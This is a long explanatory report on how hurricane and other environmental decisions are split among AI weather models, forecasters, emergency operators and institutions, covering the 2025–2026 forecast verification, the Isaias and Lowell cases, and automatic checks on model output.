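# Dividing environmental decisions among AI models, scientists, operators and institutions

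## The four parties and the path from data to decision

In a joint decision system, models and people each do part of the work that leads to one decision. Environmental agencies have run such systems for decades. Weather services forecast storms with computer models, fisheries commissions derive catch limits from formulas, and dam operators plan releases around predicted inflow. Most of these models use equations or rules that scientists wrote. In the last few years, agencies have also begun using models that learn their rules from data, and for some tasks these are already the most accurate tools available. Agencies therefore have to decide how much of the work to give to models, and the people affected by a decision need to know who is responsible for it.

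The same four parties recur in environmental decisions that use AI models. The model turns data into an output such as a storm track or a catch limit. The domain scientist, such as a meteorologist or a fisheries biologist, interprets that output. The operator acts, for example by opening a dam gate or clearing a beach. The institution holds legal authority over the decision. One body can fill two of these roles. For example, the US National Hurricane Center (NHC) employs the meteorologists who interpret the models and also issues the official forecast.

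### Hurricane Isaias, October 2026

Late on Wednesday 7 October 2026, an Air Force Reserve crew flew into Tropical Storm Isaias in the Gulf and released a dropsonde, a tube of instruments that radios back readings as it falls. It measured an average wind of 76 knots through a layer 150 metres deep. Forecasters therefore upgraded Isaias to a hurricane, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Forecast Discussion* (2026). A second aircraft then took over and scanned the storm with radar.

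By 4 a.m. on Thursday the forecasters had a new set of model runs that disagreed. Physics-based models, which solve equations for the motion of the air, put the storm's track further west than learned models, which extract patterns from past weather. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reported that conventional models had at first pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while the model from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind pointed to the western Florida Panhandle.

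The forecasters leaned towards the DeepMind track and a corrected blend of several models because these had performed best that year. A ridge of high pressure building westward from beyond the Bahamas and a trough sharpening over east Texas also gave them a physical reason to expect a turn to the north. They then had to translate the forecast track into dangers that people could act on. For Isaias, these included a storm surge (seawater that wind drives ashore) of up to 9 feet in parts of Florida, according to ABC News' *Hurricane Isaias prompts evacuation orders for Florida, Alabama counties* (2026).

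Emergency managers had to work out who should leave, and by when. Many use HURREVAC, a web platform. FEMA, the US federal emergency agency, says it combines live NHC forecasts and surge modelling with clearance times, the hours needed to empty an area. HURREVAC is not a learned system. In St. Johns County, on Florida's Atlantic coast, officials draw up plans from a regional study long before any storm, then use surge predictions to pick the zones at risk, according to the county's *How Does the County Determine Who Needs to Evacuate Before a Hurricane?* (2023). For Isaias, Escambia County, at the western end of the Panhandle, issued an order covering zones A and B, all mobile homes and low-lying areas, as the local outlet NorthEscambia.com reported alongside its *Escambia County (FL) Hurricane Updates* (2026).

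Okaloosa County, which includes Destin, used its legal authority early. It declared a local emergency at 5 p.m. on Wednesday, while Isaias was still a tropical storm, according to the Crestview News Bulletin's *Okaloosa County declares state of emergency ahead of Isaias* (2026). Residents made the final choice. WSB-TV's *Hurricane Isaias* (2026) showed that some homeowners in Navarre Beach followed the evacuation orders and others stayed. The storm came ashore near Destin at Category 2 strength.

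### What each party has that the others lack

DeepMind's developers trained their hurricane model on a global record of weather observations and a smaller set covering nearly 5,000 cyclones over 45 years, according to a news report quoted in Human Progress' *This impressive AI model predicted Hurricane Melissa's perilous growth*. No forecaster remembers that many storms, but the model's forecasts come without explanations. Michael Lowry, a hurricane specialist in Miami, said that forecasters do not know why such a model gets a forecast right or wrong.

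Meteorologists explain the physics of the storm and know how well each model has performed. A model can be better at forecasting one aspect of a storm than another. DeepMind's model led on the track of Isaias, but the NHC's blended forecast was better on the storm's strength. Forecasters also keep forecasts consistent from one update to the next, because raw model output can change sharply between six-hourly updates and coastal residents cannot evacuate and return that often.

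Operators know the local buildings and roads. In training material for emergency managers, the National Hurricane Center (2022) reproduces a survey of Hancock County, Mississippi, that sorts buildings by the storm category whose surge would reach them. The one hospital and one senior centre on the list are in the Category 3 area, while all five shelters are outside the surge areas. If the expected surge rose from Category 2 to Category 3, the county would therefore have a hospital to evacuate. Roads can matter even more. The Joint Forces Staff College's *How Evacuation Decisions Are Made* describes Hampton Roads, Virginia, where two bridge-tunnels are the only way out of one surge zone and clearance times rule out a total evacuation. A more accurate forecast of the storm's track would not increase the tunnels' capacity.

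The institution adds a mandate to decide which mistakes are acceptable. Craig Fugate, a former head of FEMA, said in an interview carried by Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2023) that historically, under a quarter of the areas officials order to evacuate suffer devastating damage, and that officials who wait for certainty run out of time. Elected officials have to decide how many needless evacuations are worth one that saves lives, because no model output contains the answer.

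### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work of a system like this into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can choose a different level of automation for each stage. An older scale, with ten levels from full human control to full machine control, encouraged people to assign a single level to the whole system.

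Isaias had heavy automation at the analysis stage and very little after it. *Using AI to Assess and Manage Environmental Risk* (Orenstein, 2025) describes a system with a quite different profile, which alerts villagers in the Indian state of Chhattisgarh when elephants come near.

| Stage | Hurricane Isaias | Elephant alerts in Chhattisgarh |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Aircraft crews and automatic sensors | A tracking system and human patrols |
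| Analysing it | Physics-based and learned models, then forecasters | AI locates herds within 10 km of villages |
| Selecting a decision | County managers, governors | A preset rule |
| Carrying it out | Officials, police, residents | Software sends the alerts |

Forecasters and then public officials can catch an error in a predicted storm track before anyone leaves home, whereas elephant alerts in Chhattisgarh go straight to villagers' phones. Sending them directly is probably sensible, since a false alert does little harm and a slow one could lead to a death. The main concern is that the system will miss a herd, because then nobody receives an alert they could question.

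A manual stage after an automated one gives people a chance to catch mistakes, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Orenstein warns that AI can produce incorrect results that are difficult to recognise, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have raised doubt. Parasuraman and colleagues point out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. In Romania, for example, the government issues over 400,000 timber transport permits a month, each with four photographs, and Orenstein reports that 200 human reviewers could not keep up. That is over 8,000 photographs per reviewer each month. Once AI does the first reading, reviewers cannot plausibly repeat it in full, so their job has to change.

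The value of a good forecast can also depend on later stages. The WMO's *Category 5 Hurricane Melissa hits Jamaica and Caribbean islands* reports that Cuba's national forecast centre sent updates to the civil defence authorities before the 2025 storm, and that they evacuated nearly 700,000 people. Cuba reported no deaths, and the WMO, the UN's weather agency, credits the evacuation. One storm cannot prove that the evacuation saved lives, but the forecast alone could not have evacuated anyone.

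### Unsafe outputs and irrelevant ones

An output is unsafe if acting on it would cause serious harm. For example, if officials had relied only on the early tracks towards Louisiana, they would have prepared the wrong coast and left the Panhandle with less time to clear its barrier islands. An unsafe output can look normal, and the physics-based models behind these tracks had not malfunctioned. Forecasters could discount the tracks because they had other forecasts to compare them with and a season's scores for each model.

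An output can be accurate and still be irrelevant to a decision because it has the wrong variable, place, scale or timing. A hurricane's category, for example, measures wind. Yet about 57% of the deaths that followed hurricane landfalls between 2013 and 2022 were freshwater drownings, against 12% from wind, according to Domestic Preparedness' *Overcoming hurricane evacuation delays to save lives*. A family beside an inland creek would be wrong to read "Category 1" as "mild", because the category doesn't measure their flood risk. The same category is highly relevant to a family in a mobile home, which gives poor protection from hurricane winds. Relevance depends on both the output and the decision, so testing the model's accuracy can't establish it.

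The same death figures make the surge maps harder to evaluate. St. Johns County calls storm surge the greatest threat to life in a hurricane, and surge did account for 49% of direct deaths between 1963 and 2012, but it accounted for only 11% in the later decade. Either surge has become the lesser danger, or evacuations work so well that few people are left in surge zones to drown. The death counts are accurate, but they can't show which explanation is right, and an official who took them as proof that surge no longer matters would be making a serious mistake.

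### Doing the work and answering for it

Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences, and it can fall on someone who did little of the work. In Alabama, Governor Kay Ivey ordered visitors to evacuate the coast at the request of local officials, according to a summary of her office's release, *Ivey Orders Mandatory Evacuation for Alabama Coast as Hurricane Isaias Nears* (2026). She was accountable for the order, though she neither ran a model nor measured a road. In Florida, it is harder for outsiders to tell who was accountable. ABC News credited Governor Ron DeSantis with the evacuation orders in seven counties, while St. Johns County describes choosing zones as a county's own task.

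State law and practice also affect who decides whether a forecast warrants an evacuation order. In South Carolina, only the governor can issue a mandatory order, whereas North Carolina's governors have that power but have usually left the decision to local leaders, according to The Conversation's *The science, skill and luck behind evacuation order calls*.

The model's developer is even further removed from the public. NHC director Michael Brennan discussed the DeepMind model's weak points with Meszaros, but Google did not respond to her questions. At present, the weather service deals with the public. Whether a developer should be legally responsible is a separate question.

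### Models, ensembles and probabilities

*Foundation Models for Environmental Science* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts environmental models by where their rules come from. Physics-based models use equations from physics, chemistry and biology. Experts can interpret them, but the equations simplify nature, and some of their quantities are hard to estimate because nobody can observe them. Learned models find patterns in observations without needing a known mechanism. They handle complicated problems well but tend to do worse on cases unlike their training data. Hybrid models build physical laws into the learning. Foundation models are large learned models that developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

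None of these labels guarantees quality. Lowry (2026) cautioned in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* against treating the AI hurricane models as interchangeable after DeepMind's success.

An ensemble is a set of model runs whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is. Forecasters usually start the runs from slightly different conditions or vary the model itself. Lowry (2026) reported in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* that DeepMind's newest experimental system has 64 runs. If 16 of the 64 storm tracks cross a county, the raw chance of a hit is 25%.

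Whether to believe that 25% depends on whether the forecasts are calibrated. Probabilities are calibrated if the event happens on a fraction *p* of the occasions when its forecast chance is *p*. Ensembles often fail this test because their members are too similar, so forecasters check them against past cases and correct them. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecaster who gave the long-run average every day would be calibrated without helping anyone make a decision.

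Calibration matters because the decision depends on whether the probability exceeds a threshold. Suppose an evacuation costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* if the storm hits, which has probability *p*. Evacuating is worthwhile on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is ten times the cost, officials should evacuate whenever the chance of a hit is above 10%, and most evacuations ordered near that threshold will prove unnecessary. Fugate's figure is a share of areas, not of storms, but the same logic applies. A model that gives 5% when the true chance is 15% would lead officials not to evacuate when they should.

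Reinforcement learning trains a model to choose actions rather than make forecasts. Developers let a program try actions, usually in a simulation, and score the results. For a reservoir, the program might try many thousands of release schedules, gaining points for electricity and losing them for floods downstream, and gradually favour the schedules that score well. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. Whoever designed the scoring has already decided how to weigh electricity against flooding, and a flaw in the simulator can become a flaw in the policy.

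A language-model agent is a text-generating model that software connects to tools, such as databases and search, so that it can work through a task in many steps. It can draft a permit review as easily as it can summarise one. *Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) proposes a division of labour for such systems in which the language model suggests competing explanations, experts calibrate how those explanations interact, and institutions set the threshold at which anyone may commit to one. Until an explanation passes that threshold, the system reports which questions remain open and what evidence would resolve them. Pareschi demonstrates the idea on an epidemic and on cyberattacks, so its value for environmental decisions is untested. He would set the threshold high where a wrong conclusion does far more harm than further investigation, but when a hurricane is offshore, investigating further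 uses up hours that people need to evacuate.

### Why environmental decisions are hard to divide

Extreme events are rare, so a learned model has few examples of the cases that matter most, and its supervisors have few chances to see how it behaves in them. Nearly 5,000 cyclones in 45 years is about 110 a year worldwide, and only a handful of those will ever hit a given county hard. A river agency would need several centuries of records to check whether a "1-in-100-year" flood really comes once a century.

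Feedback is often slow as well. Forecasters can check a predicted hurricane track within days, and Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models in weeks or months, but a catch limit may take years to show its effect on a slow-growing fish. Even a prompt result can be ambiguous. When officials evacuate a zone and the storm misses it, they learn little about whether the order was wrong, because a storm with a 20% chance of hitting should miss four times out of five.

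As the climate changes, past observations become a less reliable guide to future conditions. This affects learned models most, because they have trouble with unfamiliar cases. Physics-based models are less affected because the laws of motion still hold in a warmer atmosphere, but scientists also tune parts of these models to past observations. Someone has to judge when conditions have moved outside the range in which a model has proved reliable, and a good score over the past few seasons is not enough to decide that.

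Finally, the people harmed by a bad decision often had no part in making it. South Carolina counts nearly 1.1 million residents in its hurricane evacuation zones, but The Conversation notes that this figure excludes seasonal tourists and students at coastal colleges, who will be on the same roads. People in Hampton Roads who want to get out in time have to decide before a reliable forecast exists, because they depend on bridges and tunnels that others planned. When decisions concern fish stocks or greenhouse gases, the people harmed are even further removed from them, and many live in other countries or have not been born.

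## Hurricane forecasting: what the model does and what forecasters add

The National Hurricane Center updates its forecast for every active storm every six hours, and the forecaster on duty has about three of those hours to prepare it. The forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. *National Hurricane Center Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) records 2025 as the first season in which forecasters used AI weather models in real time. One of those models, from Google DeepMind, now predicts storms' paths more accurately than the forecasters do.

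### One six-hour cycle

*Introduction to the NHC Forecast Process* (Berg and Brown, 2013) lays out the cycle minute by minute. The NHC has since replaced some of the models it lists, but the three-hour deadline still applies. In the cycle that starts at 12:00 UTC, for example, the forecaster first estimates the storm's position, its strength and how far its winds extend. The evidence often conflicts. For Hurricane Irene in August 2011, an aircraft measured 109 knots at flight level, its surface-wind instrument read 87, and two satellite analyses gave 102 and 90. The forecaster settled on 95. Berg and Brown put the usual uncertainty in such an estimate at about 10%.

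At 13:00 the forecaster passes these estimates to a supercomputer to start the hurricane models, so human judgement shapes the model output from the beginning. Results start arriving ten minutes later, but the most elaborate models finish after the forecast is due at 15:00. The US weather service's Global Forecast System (GFS), for example, finishes its 12:00 run at about 16:00.

Forecasters therefore use the previous GFS run, from 06:00, and adjust it. That run predicted where the storm would be at 12:00, which they can now compare with its actual position. Software shifts the whole predicted track so that the two positions match. If the old run had the storm 20 miles too far west at 12:00, for example, every later point moves 20 miles east. The NHC accepts runs up to 12 hours old for this purpose. The shift corrects the starting position but not mistakes about the weather ahead.

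The forecaster then compares the individual models with a consensus, which combines several of them. The main track consensus for the Atlantic, TVCA, is a plain average of whichever member models are available. Averaging helps because models often err in different directions. If one model's forecast position is 60 miles too far east and another's is 40 miles too far west, their average is 10 miles too far east. A second consensus, HCCA, gives more weight to models that have done well and corrects for their known biases.

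An average can mislead when the models predict entirely different scenarios, as they did for Tropical Storm Nadine in 2012. If half the models predict that a storm will turn north and half that it will go south, the average may be a track that none of them predicts. The forecaster can drop the models that look wrong and average the rest, although Berg and Brown warn that choosing which to drop is very difficult.

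Finally, the forecaster decides how far to move from the last official forecast. Forecasters usually move in small steps, because a large change that has to be reversed six hours later damages the NHC's credibility. This worked well for Hurricane Dennis in July 2005. The models had pointed to the far western Florida Panhandle, then shifted sharply towards New Orleans. Forecasters moved the official track only as far as Alabama. Twelve hours later most of the models shifted back east, which left the official forecast near the middle of the group and very close to the track Dennis took.

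Forecasters follow the models when many of them support a change. In a practice storm called Mallory, from the National Hurricane Center's *National Weather Service Products* (2025), nearly all the models shift west, so the previous forecast is now near the eastern edge of their range. The forecaster moves the track west, close to the consensus.

At 14:00 the forecaster reviews the draft with local weather offices and the military, and they discuss which coasts need warnings. The forecast goes out at 15:00 with a written discussion that the forecaster signs. The forecaster may depart from any model or consensus, and the NHC is responsible for the official forecast.

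### How the NHC measures skill

An average error of 50 nautical miles (about 93 km) might be excellent for an erratic storm and poor for a steady one. The NHC therefore compares each forecast with a simple baseline:

skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that uses the storm's position, recent motion and strength, the date and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the surrounding atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, the official two-day forecast was off by 53.4 nautical miles on average and CLIPER5 by 190.6, so the skill was 100 × (190.6 − 53.4) / 190.6, or 72%. A score of zero means the forecast was no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it was worse.

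A season can look quite different when judged by error than by skill. Two-day track error in 2025 was 9% below the average of the previous five years, but skill rose by only one percentage point because the storms were slightly easier to predict and the baseline improved too. The three-day error in wind strength rose by 45%, from 10.9 to 15.8 knots, yet skill rose from 43% to 50% because the baseline's error had grown even more.

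The correction for difficulty is imperfect, especially at long range. Cangialosi and colleagues report that from 1990 to 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variation in official track error one day ahead, but only 23% at five days. They also caution against relying on the correction for a single storm.

### Track forecasts in 2025

The NHC issued 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025, well below the long-term average of about 325. Mean official track errors ranged from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, and were below the five-year average at every interval. DeepMind's model still had smaller errors at most intervals. The table gives mean track errors in nautical miles over the same set of forecasts, so its official figures differ slightly from the season averages.

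| Hours ahead | Official forecast | DeepMind | HCCA consensus | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 26.8 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 46.0 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 78.9 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 128.6 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 221.3 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 362.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind "slightly outperformed" the official forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" fits the 12-hour result, but from 24 to 72 hours DeepMind's errors were 15% to 18% smaller. The official forecast was marginally better at five days, based on only 59 forecasts. In the eastern Pacific, DeepMind's lead was largest at long range. Its four-day error was 57 nautical miles, compared with 78 for the official forecast.

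These figures contradict what the National Hurricane Center (NHC) tells the public. Its guide *NHC Track and Intensity Models*, updated in June 2026, states that official forecasts have smaller average errors than any individual model. Wallace Hogsett, then the centre's science officer, made a similar claim in the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026). The claim was very nearly true for track in 2024, but it was no longer true in 2025. In 2024, the official track forecast beat the individual models in almost all cases, according to PreventionWeb's *Which hurricane models should you trust in 2025?* (2025).

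Blending probably accounts for part of the gap. By June 2026, DeepMind's model was one of six in TVCA, so it had a sixth of the weight when all six were available. If the other five models agree on a track and DeepMind's is 60 miles east of it, the consensus moves only 10 miles east.

The low weight also limits the damage when a trusted model fails. The GFS had its worst Atlantic season in over two decades in 2025, largely because it wrongly predicted that Hurricane Melissa would turn away before reaching Jamaica. Forecasters can't know in advance which model will have a year like that. DeepMind had no earlier hurricane season to be judged on, so forecasters' caution in 2025 was reasonable even though it made their forecasts less accurate. That caution is harder to justify after a second strong season.

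### Wind strength and rapid intensification

Forecasters have predicted wind strength about as well as DeepMind's model. In the Atlantic in 2025, their official forecasts were better by a knot at 12 hours and 1.5 knots at five days, while the model was better by less than a knot from 36 to 60 hours. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were better at every interval, by up to 2.7 knots.

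The hardest cases involve rapid intensification, a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. The NHC scores these forecasts by dividing the number of correctly predicted episodes by the total number of correct predictions, false alarms and missed episodes. If forecasters predict ten episodes, six of them happen, and three others occur that they didn't predict, the score is 6/13, or 0.46. Correctly predicting that a storm will not intensify rapidly doesn't raise the score.

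Between 2023 and 2025 the official forecasts scored higher than the real-time models on this measure, but DeepMind's hurricane model was available only in 2025. Results from that year alone are mixed. Cangialosi reports in *What the Models Do and What they Don't Do* that the NHC beat nearly all the models on the Atlantic's rapid-intensification cases. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that in a separate test of probability forecasts across both basins, DeepMind's ensemble was the best model two to three days ahead but struggled at shorter range.

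Hurricane Melissa is the best example of what forecasters add. Five days before landfall, when Melissa was a 40-knot tropical storm, they predicted it would be over western Jamaica at 125 knots, according to Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*. It struck at 160 knots, far above that early forecast, but they gave nearly three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. They predicted its strength more accurately than every model for forecasts up to 96 hours ahead. DeepMind's model predicted its track as well as they did or slightly better.

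They did worse with Hurricane Erick, which hit southern Mexico in June 2025 after strengthening much faster than they had predicted. Even so, this is a large change from 2013, when Berg and Brown wrote that the NHC rarely forecast rapid changes in strength.

### The European AI model's intensity error

The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts also runs an AI model. In 2025, its track forecasts were better than the official ones, but its wind forecasts were no better than the no-skill baseline. Michael Lowry, writing for Local 10, later described the skill of the wind forecasts as essentially negative.

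Lowry attributes much of the problem to training. The model learned from a coarse reconstruction of past weather, and its training rewarded a small average error, which encourages it to smooth out extremes. Suppose one of two neighbouring grid squares will have 100-knot winds and the other 40-knot winds, and each is equally likely to have the stronger winds. Forecasting 70 knots for both minimises the expected squared error but understates the strongest wind by 30 knots. DeepMind reduced this problem by including the recorded strengths of past hurricanes in the training data.

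The European Centre's physics-based model has the same weakness. Its two-day wind error in the Atlantic in 2025 was 24.3 knots, against 22.9 for the baseline, a skill of −6%. Both learned and physics-based global models miss the fine detail near a hurricane's core.

One run of the European AI model can therefore contain a useful track forecast and an unsafe wind forecast. An official who trusted the whole output because the track had been accurate would prepare for a much weaker storm than the one that arrived. The NHC guards against this by choosing models separately for each task, so the forecaster on duty does not have to remember the weakness. Its simple track consensus includes the European physics-based model, while its simple intensity consensus includes neither European model.

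In August 2026 the European Centre introduced a correction that adjusts the predicted winds after the model has run. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that it cut the error by a factor of three in tests on 2025 storms. That figure deserves some caution, because a third of the baseline's two-day Atlantic error would be under 8 knots, well below DeepMind's 12.3, and the developers tested the correction on storms whose outcomes they already knew. The correction also applies only to the model's single run, while forecasters rely more on the ensemble, which remained uncorrected for the 2026 season.

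### Isaias, Lowell and the 2026 season

DeepMind extended its lead in 2026. James Franklin, a former NHC branch chief, compiled track errors for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific through 6 September. DeepMind's errors were up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. It roughly matched the official forecast on wind strength, where HCCA did best. In mid-October Lowry reported that DeepMind still led in track forecasting in both the Atlantic and the Pacific.

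These figures are preliminary and depend heavily on Pacific storms. The Atlantic produced ten named storms and only one hurricane, Isaias, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (Commander, 2026) reported 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. The NHC published its full verification of the 2025 season at the end of March 2026, so final figures for 2026 are probably several months away.

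Lowry cites an analysis of Isaias by HurriLab, a weather technology company that Hogsett founded after leaving the NHC. In that analysis, the European and American physics-based ensembles brought the storm ashore at least 24 hours too late, and their track errors were more than double the five-year average. Three days ahead, DeepMind's model predicted the landfall time to within a few hours. An emergency manager who relied on the physics-based ensembles would have expected an extra day to clear the coast. Meszaros reported that the NHC blend had an advantage in forecasting the storm's strength, but one hurricane is weak evidence for a general rule.

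Hurricane Lowell brushed the westernmost Hawaiian islands in early September. In the 72 hours before its closest approach, its track shifted well to the east, putting Kauaʻi and Niʻihau at risk of a direct hit. DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error of any forecast, including the official one, but its predictions jumped from run to run before settling on the eastward shift. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin judged that it reached the right track sooner and was more consistent about timing.

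Both findings can be true. The average error covers every forecast of the storm's position, including many over open ocean. Franklin examined how the predictions for one critical time, the storm's closest approach to Hawaii, changed as that time drew near. That test was more relevant to an official on Kauaʻi.

### Tasks that forecasters still do better

The 2025 results suggest that forecasters would have predicted storm tracks one to three days ahead better by following DeepMind. The case is stronger for their other work, such as gathering the observations that models need. In September 2025 Hurricane Humberto and the system that became Hurricane Imelda were so close together that each could affect the other's path, and the models disagreed about where Imelda would go. To give the models more data, the NHC sent a research jet around both systems in a single flight, which it had never done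 before. DeepMind's forecasts start from the European Centre's analysis of current conditions, so they probably benefit from such flights too.

Forecasters also have to explain why a storm will turn or strengthen. Cangialosi rates the AI models as good for track and intensity but not for analysing the environment around a storm, so forecasters still need the physics-based and statistical models for that. From 2023 to 2025, forecasters' official predictions of how far a storm's damaging winds extend were more skilful than the consensus. DeepMind now contributes to that consensus, so the advantage may shrink.

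Forecasters also use their judgement to estimate the probability that a patch of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone. In 2025 they made 664 of these forecasts for the Atlantic. Their two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but storms formed more often than forecast when the seven-day probability was 10% to 30%.

Users can also judge the official forecast's uncertainty from its long record. The NHC's forecast cone uses circles large enough to have contained two-thirds of official track errors over the previous five years. In the Atlantic in 2026, the radius is 62 nautical miles at two days and 200 at five. A planner can therefore expect the storm's centre to fall outside a given circle about one time in three. DeepMind's record is much shorter, and scores from an earlier version are only a rough guide to the current one because Google, a private supplier, changes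 the system often. Google updated the software that locates storms in September 2025 and raised the maximum ensemble from 50 runs to 1,000 for 2026.

### What consistency costs and whom it helps

Moving the forecast in small steps can improve accuracy or reduce it. Forecasters use judgement rather than a formula, but a simple rule shows why. Suppose the official track always moves halfway to the latest model track, and the model jumps 80 miles west, so the official track moves 40 miles. If the jump was a fluke, the official forecast is 40 miles wrong instead of 80. If the jump was right and the model stays there, the official forecast is 40 miles short at first, 20 miles short six hours later and 10 miles short after 12 hours.

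Changing the forecast in small steps therefore works well when most jumps in the models' forecasts are noise, as with Dennis. Consistency doesn't seem to have made the NHC less accurate than the older models. From 2023 to 2025, its official Atlantic forecasts for four and five days ahead were more accurate and more consistent than those of the American, European and British physics-based models and HCCA. They were about as accurate as TVCA's and more consistent.

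DeepMind changes the trade-off between accuracy and consistency, because a jump in a more accurate model's forecast is more likely to be real. Lowry writes that the NHC accepts some loss of accuracy for consistency, but the published scores do not show how much. Consistency does not explain all of the 15% to 18% gap in 2025, because the weight forecasters gave to weaker models also contributed.

Whether it helps to trade some accuracy for a steadier forecast depends on the user. A port that can close and reopen its terminals in a few hours would probably prefer the most accurate track at every update. A county that needs 30 hours to clear its coast may not have time to restart an evacuation it cancelled when the track swung away, so steadiness is valuable while it prepares. When it has to give the order, though, it needs the best available estimate, because a forecast that lags behind a real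 shift in the track could lead it to evacuate the wrong stretch of coast.

Errors in miles and knots can't settle this question. A better test would apply a county's evacuation threshold to each successive DeepMind and NHC forecast for past storms, then count how often each source would have triggered an order in time, triggered one needlessly or reversed one already given. Franklin's comparison for Lowell is closer to this test, but it covers only one storm.

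## Automatic checks on model output

A forecaster at the National Hurricane Center compares several models before any of them affects a public warning. Many environmental models run too often, or act too quickly, for anyone to do that. Software therefore has to check their inputs and outputs, and block suspect results or refer them to a person.

A model with a known defect makes it easier to judge these checks. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) built one by training FourCastNet, an AI weather model, on weather from 1979 to 2015 with the stronger tropical cyclones (roughly Categories 3 to 5) removed. For comparison, they trained one version on the full record and another with the same amount of data removed at random. They tested all three on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

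The defective version forecast everyday weather, storm tracks and weaker storms about as well as the others, so its average scores looked normal. It failed on the strongest storms. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 mph in a day. The researchers made 255 forecasts of Lee with the defective version, and in every one the storm weakened at first and its central pressure then stayed above 980 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, and Category 5 begins at about 970 hectopascals in the researchers' data. In almost all the forecasts from the fully trained version, the pressure fell below that level, though about a day late. An official using the defective version would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and seen no sign of a problem.

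### Data and physics

Input quality control compares each observation with plausible limits, nearby readings and the previous reading from the same instrument. It catches a thermometer that reads −60°C in July or a river gauge stuck on one value. Genuine extremes are harder to distinguish from errors, because a reading five degrees above the local record could come from a faulty sensor or a historic heatwave. Strict limits may discard the most important observation of the year, but loosening them lets more faulty readings through.

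Data can pass these checks and still be uncertain. The European Centre produces both ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and a separate operational analysis, which it uses to start its daily forecasts. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) compared the two for 2022 in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*. ERA5 contained about 623,000 local heat records and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 appeared in both. Many of the others nearly matched in place or date. Even so, software that checks whether a record has been broken would often get different results from the two sources.

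Software can check model output against physical limits and reject negative rainfall, or a reservoir forecast in which more water leaves than the inflow and storage could supply. Such checks catch coding errors, mismatched units and runs that have become numerically unstable. A few runs of the defective FourCastNet reached Category 5 pressures, but only because they were becoming unstable. A good limit check would have removed them and kept the runs that forecast a moderate storm.

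A more demanding check tests the balance of forces inside a cyclone. Above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure difference should roughly equal the centrifugal and Coriolis forces:

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

Here *Z* is the height of a constant-pressure surface, *r* the distance from the storm's centre, *V* the wind speed, *g* gravity and *f* the strength of the Coriolis effect at that latitude. Storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. Forecasts from the defective and the fully trained FourCastNet both violated it by similar amounts within about 200 km of the centre, so the check would have rejected useful forecasts along with dangerous ones.

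Other forecasts look physically consistent but are still wrong. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) examined how closely a cyclone's wind follows its central pressure. Two AI ensembles had rank correlations of −0.83 and −0.84, close to the −0.88 in the European Centre's analyses, yet both made the storms too weak. If a model understates both a storm's wind and its drop in pressure, a test of the relationship between them won't catch the error.

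### Second models and ensemble spread

Comparing two models catches errors that only one of them makes. Comparison with the fully trained FourCastNet would have revealed the defective one, but another model trained on the same incomplete record would probably have produced similar output.

AI weather models share much of their training data. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) found that different AI models' forecasts of broken records were correlated, and concluded that the models tend to make errors on the same events. The correlation alone is weak evidence of shared errors, because two accurate models would also agree. Stronger evidence is that the AI models all tended to underpredict record heat, while the physics-based model's errors were more evenly spread. A physics-based model is therefore a better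 check on an AI model than a second AI model would be, although the physics-based model may start from the same analysis of current conditions and share any error in it.

When an AI model and a physics-based model disagree, software can't simply choose the one with the better average score. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined typhoons from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, predicted their tracks better overall than physics-based models did, but it was worse on rare sudden turns such as Typhoon Khanun's in 2023.

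A wide ensemble spread indicates that a forecast is uncertain, but runs can agree and still be wrong, as all 255 forecasts of Lee did. The European Centre's physics-based ensemble failed in a similar way before London's record heat of 19 July 2022. As the day approached, its runs clustered below the temperature London reached, and at 36 and 12 hours ahead every run was too cool. Software that treated narrow spread as a sign of reliability would have passed those forecasts.

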